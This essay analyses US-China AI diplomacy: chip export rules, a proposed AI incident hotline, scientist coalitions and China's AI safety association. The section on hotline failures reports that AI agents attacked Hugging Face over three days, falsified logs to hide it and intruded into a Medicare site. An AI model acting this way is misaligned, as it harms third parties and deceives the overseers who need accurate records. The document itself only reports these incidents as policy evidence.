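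Military alliances provide some evidence about whether agreements last. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in a 2009 article that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a leader with a different base of support took over, but that democracies were not. If this carries over to AI, the greatest danger on the Chinese side would come with Xi's successor, and changes of American president would matter less than many people fear. Trump's exit from the Iran nuclear deal is a counterexample, though one case doesn't overturn a statistical pattern.

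Veto players may also accept an agreement but weaken its terms. *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements* (Elsig and Allee, 2017) found that veto players systematically shape what trade agreements include and leave out. Security agencies could weaken an AI agreement by agreeing to report only the accidents that none of them minds disclosing.

### The chip rule and the midterms

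The American chip rule of 16 November took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a Chinese company with more than the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer.

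The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS then issued a rule restricting remote access without waiting for the bill. Anyone in Beijing who had taken the office's published advice as settled American policy would have been surprised.

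The US rule on rented computing could endanger an AI agreement indirectly, by ending the trade truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to HeadTopics. Public comments on the rule close on 19 January, nine days after the truce expires. If the dispute ended the truce, Chinese officials who favour the incident channel would find it harder to defend at home, and China's win-set, the range of agreements that could gain enough domestic support, would shrink. The rule did not break a US commitment, because the United States had not promised to leave rented computing alone. Nor did hardliners issue it without the negotiators' knowledge, since the Treasury both leads the AI talks and directed the rule.

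Elections can also change whose consent an agreement needs. In October 1994, the Clinton administration promised North Korea 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The deal wasn't a treaty, so the Senate did not vote on it. Less than three weeks later, the Republicans won both chambers of Congress. Many of them disliked the deal, Congress was slow to provide the money, and shipments often arrived late. North Korean officials complained of bad faith, although the president had wanted the oil to arrive on time. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, so the late oil doesn't fully explain its failure.

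After the Republican losses in the 2026 midterms, Democrats could in principle disrupt the incident channel, since a majority in one chamber is enough to hold up money for the channel's staff. The two chambers together could also pass new chip controls, though they would need a two-thirds majority in each to override a presidential veto.

Under the trade model, the question is whether Democrats would be more opposed to an agreement than the people whose consent it already needs. They probably wouldn't be on incident reporting, where Trump's dislike of regulation seems the larger obstacle. On chips, lawmakers in both parties want tougher limits than Trump does, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes growing scrutiny from both parties. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The midterms therefore make it harder to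 trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, but they may do little harm to a modest incident-reporting channel that requires no concessions on chips. Democrats might still attack the channel just to deny Trump a success.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "we will never have a problem" as long as they were both in charge. He meant this as reassurance, but it gives others little reason to rely on the relationship after he leaves office in January 2029. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The incident channel therefore rests on an understanding between leaders, which puts it in the first column of the table. They could create it quickly, but either leader could abandon it with as little delay.

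Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted by HeadTopics, thinks Chinese officials see Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If so, they have reason to put less trust in any American promise that his successor would have to keep.

### When Xi agrees but others must deliver

No Chinese legislature or court is likely to stop Xi from signing an AI agreement or from abandoning one. This weakens his negotiators in one respect, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship, as Putnam observes, can't plausibly claim that domestic pressure prevents a concession. American negotiators can worry less about whether China will approve a deal and more about whether Chinese officials and companies will carry it out.

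The Covid-19 pandemic shows how a reporting system can fail below the leadership. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Chinese government built an online system through which hospitals could report outbreaks directly to Beijing. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system, as *The New York Times* reported in March 2020. National officials learned of the outbreak at the end of the month, partly from documents leaked online. They then held back information themselves. The Associated Press found that the authorities did not publish the virus's genome until more than a week after government laboratories decoded it. From abroad, this deliberate withholding looked the same as the earlier failure, which national officials had not chosen.

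An AI accident would be handled by a system with fewer settled procedures. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that China has no central body for AI safety, and that some of the agencies that share oversight lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced specialists work in private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or internal records. The people who could recognise a dangerous failure therefore often lack the power to make a company explain it.

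Xi could order the agencies to cooperate, and they probably would, but he could not quickly give them experienced staff. An order also would not remove a local official's reasons for protecting a company that brings in investment. Xi's harsh treatment of disloyalty might make such officials report an accident promptly, or hide it for as long as they could.

### How the incident channel could fail in good faith

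A warning through the incident channel would depend on four steps. A company has to notice the accident and tell its government, officials have to decide it is serious enough to pass on, staff have to send the message, and someone on the other side has to get it to people who can act. If each step works 90 percent of the time, a warning gets through only 66 percent of the time, even if nobody wants to hide anything.

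A company may not know what its own AI agents have done. On 11 July 2026, OpenAI agents began a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and VOA reports that they falsified logs to conceal their activity. In its August report, OpenAI said it had worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the platform had been Chinese, nobody in the US government could have warned Beijing for more than a week, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its agents.

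A company that knows of a safety incident may have no duty to tell the government. Lee and Hedlin note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report such incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. September's White House accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators either. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting arrangements, but it isn't a regulator and can't enforce them.

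California's law requires reports but generally allows 15 days to file them, and it covers a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare site in June would probably not have qualified.

The two governments must also agree on which accidents count. In September they did not define "incident", explain how the channel would work or say which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, expected a warning when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

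An intrusion like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. If Chinese officials used Triolo's and American officials used Chan's, the Chinese would think the Americans were hiding intrusions, and the Americans would think the Chinese were wasting their time. Chan's stricter threshold would miss early signs of trouble, but Triolo's might produce so many messages that the staff stopped reading them carefully.

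Security agencies could slow down even a well-defined channel. A warning may reveal how a model works or a software flaw that a spy agency is using. If such an agency can block messages, officials may spend hours negotiating the wording while the accident gets worse. In a laboratory experiment, *Veto power in committees* (2010) found that groups with one veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus, and that veto holders were less willing to compromise than other members.

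Staffing is the easiest problem to solve, but neither government seems to have solved it. The channel was still not working in mid-November, and Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Lee and Hedlin put the main American institute's annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* cites the lack of private-sector involvement as another reason for doubt, since most warnings would have to come from private companies.

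### Telling involuntary failure from cheating

A government that has deliberately kept quiet can blame a slow agency or a confused company, though repeating the excuse makes it less believable. Putnam recognised this problem and thought that concern for reputation would limit such excuses but not prevent them.

Regular tests would make silence on a hotline easier to interpret. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow send test messages every hour. If a line between Washington and Beijing passed all its tests and then went silent during a real accident, a technical fault or an unstaffed desk would be an unlikely explanation, but a frightened official without instructions could still be the reason.

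The kinds of accidents that go unreported can help distinguish carelessness from concealment. Suppose an American monitoring team learns of ten minor Chinese accidents and ten embarrassing ones. If carelessness were the problem, about the same share of each group should go unreported. If warnings came for nine of the minor accidents but only two of the embarrassing ones, someone was choosing what to hide. That person might be Xi, but might equally be a company founder or a city official who kept the news from Beijing. The comparison is hard to make because foreign analysts would mostly hear about accidents whose effects had crossed the border.

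When a warning is not sent, the leader's later actions help show whether the leader ordered the silence or someone else blocked the warning. A leader who wanted it sent has reason to find out who stopped it, share the missing details, even if late, and change the procedure. Dismissing an official is weaker evidence, because a leader who ordered the silence might also want a scapegoat. Changing the procedure is harder to fake, since it leaves less excuse for another silence.

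When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours, perhaps because nobody below the top leaders dared to speak first. But sometimes a government makes clear that its silence is deliberate. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry then announced the refusal and blamed the American use of force.

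If Chinese officials mistook a late American warning for concealment and suspended the channel, they would discredit the Americans who had argued for it. But if they excused every lapse, American agencies and companies would learn that they could withhold warnings without consequence.

The governments could make such mistakes rarer by promising only what they can deliver. President Carter said the leaders at the 1978 economic summit in Bonn had been careful to do this. For the incident channel, each government could promise a warning within a day of learning about an accident, instead of within a day of the accident itself. Neither would then break its promise because a company had not told it about an accident. Each would also have to show when it learned of the accident, which requires compulsory, dated reports from companies. American federal law does not yet require such reports.

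## How internal division can open channels between rivals

The people who can obstruct an agreement may also have colleagues or customers in the rival country. A Chinese computer scientist who fears that humans will lose control of AI may agree more about that danger with an American colleague than with a local official who wants investment. A rival's divisions may therefore help by giving outsiders more people to approach.

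The argument has three premises:

1. Factions in the two countries share some aims.
2. They can exchange information that their governments cannot.
3. What they learn reaches the people who make decisions.

Shared aims are fairly easy to find in AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about rogue AI systems. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Yao also told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. He gives this warning at home as well, so it is probably not meant just for foreigners.

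People who share an aim can still disagree about the means. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that open-source models make problems easier to detect. Her view also suits Chinese companies, which release many open models. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that open-sourcing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe.

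People can speak more frankly in unofficial contacts than in negotiations. A negotiator who admits that his country's safety tests miss dangerous behaviour weakens his position, whereas a scientist can say so at a conference and ask how others test for it. But the US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research centre, on its export-control Entity List. American officials also worry that technical cooperation would help China build more dangerous systems.

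Scientists may not be independent of their governments either. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites a 1960 letter from the Soviet archives in which the head of the Academy of Sciences proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that a delegation attend a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists discuss nuclear weapons. Delegates who needed such permission could hardly speak freely, but they could report to someone powerful at home.

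### Transnational coalitions

A transnational coalition is a group of people in different countries who work for the same policy change. In 1994 the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued that such a coalition needs access to each country's political system and local partners who can gather enough support to win. A centralised state offers few points of access because only the people at the top matter, but a coalition that persuades them can change policy quickly. Access is easier in a decentralised state, where some legislator or agency will usually listen, but the coalition then has to build a majority, which its opponents may later undo.

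His main example was "common security", the idea that neither side in the Cold War could be safe unless the other felt safe too. West European social democrats and peace researchers developed the idea, and an international commission named after the Swedish politician Olof Palme published a report on it in 1982. One member of the commission, Georgi Arbatov, ran a Moscow institute that studied the United States. He later advised Gorbachev, who endorsed the idea in a major speech in February 1986. West German politicians took about ten years to accept it, but by then it had support from the centre-left to the centre-right. American supporters easily found sympathetic members of Congress, but most policymakers in Washington never accepted the idea.

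These three countries differed in many other ways, and the theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Before Gorbachev, similar exchanges had almost no effect on Soviet policy. Risse-Kappen attributed this to leaders who did not want to listen. To predict anything, an observer would have to know in advance whether a leader is receptive, and can't infer that from the structure of the state.

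Evangelista's 1995 article is a somewhat better test because it follows one country as its structure changed. After 1989, as Soviet politics opened up, foreign and Soviet advocates of disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less successful in getting them carried out. The theory predicts this, although the Soviet Union was also collapsing at the time.

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site to show that outsiders could detect a secret test. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange the project, and within months American seismologists were working near the Soviet site. The scientists quickly found allies in the U.S. House of Representatives, which voted that year for a one-year pause in testing, but the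 Reagan administration and its supporters in Congress, including some leading Democrats, defeated the measure. The project showed that outsiders could check a test ban, but it did not end testing. The Soviet government, which had stopped its own tests in 1985, resumed them in 1987.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that such contacts "at times" played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. A *Physics Today* review of the book says that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

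Power is more centralised in Xi's China than in the United States. Foreigners who want to influence Chinese AI policy probably need a Chinese partner whom a top leader trusts. Chinese scientists could find a sympathetic American senator much more easily, but that senator could still be outvoted.

### How China got an AI safety association

The founding of China's AI safety association is a recent test of the argument. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that Chinese officials attended, the American and British governments announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test AI for dangers. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign AI policy specialists told the Chinese side that China would need its own institute to be considered for an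 invitation.

Some Chinese experts who were already worried about AI began pressing the government to create an AI safety institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July the party leadership, in its plan for the economy, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The plan did not specify which risks the system would cover, but it gave the advocates an authoritative text to cite.

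Several groups then competed to become the Chinese institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national body. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a Chinese AI safety network in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a similarly named body as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were also competing to control the new body. They were still arguing in November, when the international network held its first meeting, without China.

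The outcome was a compromise. In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose one of them. The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry as a counterweight to the safety specialists. The name also looks like a compromise, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

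The foreign opening seems to have mattered because it gave the advocates an argument that other officials could accept. An official who thought loss of control was science fiction could still object to China being left out of an international group. The competition among agencies suggests that several saw value in the idea, but it also helps explain why the result was too weak to threaten any of them.

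As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Several of its members test AI models, but the association itself does not.

Sheehan was still unsure after the May 2026 summit whether the organization had any power beyond that of its members. He had heard that it comes under the NDRC, China's planning agency, although it isn't formally part of the government. He also commented on a draft of the 2025 paper, so his account and the paper's aren't fully independent.

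Singer and colleagues see a hint of the association's domestic influence in an April 2025 Politburo study session, which warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the party had called for AI safety supervision nine months earlier, before the association existed, and DeepSeek's success had given leaders other reasons to discuss AI.

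The pledges that Chinese companies have signed are better evidence of foreign ideas spreading. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, only one Chinese company, Zhipu, joined a set of international safety commitments, and two more joined in Paris. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese version from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. The pledges are not law, but companies seem more willing to accept a foreign idea when a Chinese body presents it as its own.

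### Matching people to topics

Foreigners who contact CnAISDA will reach well-connected experts, but not necessarily anyone who can make a decision. Sheehan sees this problem throughout the Chinese system, where the people best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power, and those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. He therefore suggests working with different Chinese counterparts on different subjects.

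| Subject | Suggested counterpart | Point to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests and standards for frontier models | CAC and the bodies under it | Has a direct line to Xi's chief of staff, but little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Has ties to several senior leaders, but nobody outside knows how well it coordinates ministries |
| The direction of the science and its long-term effects | Science ministry | Advises top leaders, but has little direct say over rules |
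| Industrial uses and standards | Industry ministry | Does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules |
| International governance | Foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission | The ministry's arms control department now coordinates its AI work |

An American negotiator can't choose from this list, because the Chinese government picks its own delegates. Sheehan thought the NDRC or the foreign ministry would probably lead the delegation, under Vice Premier He Lifeng. Sheehan added that a vice-minister of finance had reportedly helped arrange the dialogue, so the finance ministry might keep a coordinating role even though it has little to do with AI policy.

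A mixed delegation could ease the problem of power by pairing technical staff from the CAC with someone from a party commission. The 2024 Geneva talks are a precedent, because the party's foreign affairs commission took part, although the party usually leaves diplomacy to state bodies. But technical staff may say less when a powerful official is listening.

How much authority the participants need depends on the purpose of the talks. Sheehan expects the most important safety measures to be ones that each government adopts for its own reasons, not in exchange for a promise. If so, a conversation about test methods with the CAC's standards committee could be valuable even if nobody in the room could sign an agreement. An American seeking a promise about reporting accidents would need to talk to someone who can give orders to the ministries.

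### Unofficial talks and the nuclear statement

Track-two talks have the same weakness, because their participants can speak fairly freely but cannot commit a government. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years, including the Brookings Institution since 2019. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere had taken part in unpublicised meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

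Some ideas from such meetings do seem to have reached more official documents. At an IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Eleven months later, a document circulated at CnAISDA's launch called for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early warning about systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, signed IDAIS statements and then helped build CnAISDA, so they could easily have carried the idea from one to the other. This is evidence that unofficial talks influenced a government-backed body, but not that they changed what any Chinese company must do.

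The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons is much harder to connect with track-two talks. Although its subject was close to what Fu's centre and its American partners had been discussing, official diplomacy could have produced it without their help. The US government had adopted human control as a rule for its own nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

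There seems to be no good public evidence that a track-two proposal changed either government's position. Unofficial meetings may still have helped by familiarizing Chinese officials with the subject. Better evidence would be an official crediting the talks, or language from the talks reappearing in the statement. Both kinds of evidence exist in the Soviet case. Gorbachev's 1986 speech closely resembled the Palme commission's report, and he later called his views close or identical to the commission's.

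### How one country's conduct strengthens another's factions

A government can also influence a rival's factions without talking to them. *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992) reworks two models that Jervis described. In the spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid, so threats make it more hostile. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy and feels secure, so it takes concessions as a sign of weakness. Glaser points out that a rival can be greedy and insecure at once, which makes both threats and concessions risky.

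Glaser also argues that a country's policy can change even if its leaders learn nothing new, because another country's actions shift the balance of power among its factions. A threat helps officials who had predicted hostility. Moderates can reply that the other side is only reacting to their own country's earlier actions, but he thinks they will probably lose that argument unless the other side soon rewards restraint.

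If he is right, the effect of American policy on Chinese factions depends partly on what China did just beforehand.

| China's previous act | If the United States then eases its policy | If the United States then tightens it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Moderates can argue that restraint pays | Hardliners can argue that restraint earns nothing |
| Retaliation | Hardliners can argue that pressure works | Moderates can argue that pressure provokes; hardliners can argue that America was hostile anyway |

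In 2025 China withheld rare earths and Trump backed down in the trade war, so Chinese officials who favoured pressure could claim success. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls while the trade truce was holding, so the same officials could argue that restraint had achieved nothing. American policy may therefore have helped Chinese hardliners both when it softened and when it hardened. This is an inference from Glaser's theory, because outsiders can't hear these arguments.

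Chip controls also affect the debate within China about self-reliance. Each new restriction helps officials who want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and weakens executives who would rather buy from Nvidia. But the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips long before the controls of October 2022. Selling China better chips might not reverse that policy, since China declined to import many of the H200s that Trump offered.

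The same act can push two officials in opposite directions. China's restrictions on rare earths seem to have made Lutnick more cautious about provoking Beijing, while slow deliveries helped turn Bessent against China. A Chinese official who treated the United States as a single actor would have expected only one of these effects.

A government may reasonably accept the political damage. Glaser says the military benefits of a competitive policy can exceed the political benefits of cooperation. If an export control kept advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, it might be worth giving Chinese hardliners another argument. He is less sure about toughness towards a country where hardliners have just taken over, and thinks it would probably backfire if that country's institutions are bad at assessing other countries' motives. Officials who fear a purge may well be bad at this, because they have reason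 to tell the leader what he expects to hear.

### Working with the friendly parts of a government

Chinese leaders have put much of their effort into Trump himself. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes how Xi broke with decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport in Shenzhen and hugging him. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Trump was "Xi's best option". She advised Chinese negotiators to work with the friendly parts of Trump's team and said China should hold off on new rare earth controls. Glaser's theory supports holding off, since another embargo would help Americans who already want tighter restrictions.

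The results so far are mixed. Trump called Xi a friend in Shenzhen on 19 November, and four days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed. The friendship may help explain why the department listed no companies inside China, but the department had already been avoiding such listings for a year. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, described the meeting as the friendliest of the year but cautioned against "excessive illusions", because it would not change America's choice to compete.

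A friendly leader can also lose influence. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Bloomberg that Democrats were preparing to push for strict chip controls once the new Congress meets in January. Trump could veto a bill, but he could not stop Democrats from holding hearings. If China's leaders rely on him alone, they may have few other contacts when he leaves office.

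### Discredited friends and mixed messages

A foreign government can discredit a faction by courting it. In 2006 the Bush administration asked Congress for $75 million to promote democracy in Iran. Prominent Iranian reformers, including the Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, objected because the money made it easier for their government to treat them as American agents.

Advocates of selling chips to China face a similar danger. Allegations about a chip executive's personal ties to China can make it easier to attack people who defend the sales, even when the allegations have no bearing on whether the sales are good policy.

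The risk is smaller when contacts are open and official, and when they concern something the other country's hardliners also want. The Chinese advocates of a safety institute could present it as a way to gain China a seat at an international meeting, which even a nationalist could support. An incident channel could appeal to security officials because it might warn them of an attack. A government can also help moderates without contacting them, by rewarding the restraint they argued for. None of this removes the risk, and open, official talks are usually less frank.

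Another objection is that many channels carry mixed messages. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, discussed a settlement with the American journalist John Scali under which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's advisers took this as an offer from Moscow, but Soviet records later suggested that Feklisov had no instructions to make one.

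Private contacts helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and both men had authority to pass messages between their leaders. Having many channels is therefore less dangerous than not knowing which of them can commit a government. The American and Chinese governments could name one channel for commitments on AI and treat what people say elsewhere as exploratory.

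Contradictions can also be informative. If a Chinese scientist and a CAC official describe the same testing rule differently, an American can infer that the rule is unsettled or that one of them is badly informed, and can ask a third person. An American who spoke only to the official might mistake one agency's view for China's. The Allied ambassadors made a similar mistake in 1918 when they relied on Japan's foreign minister.
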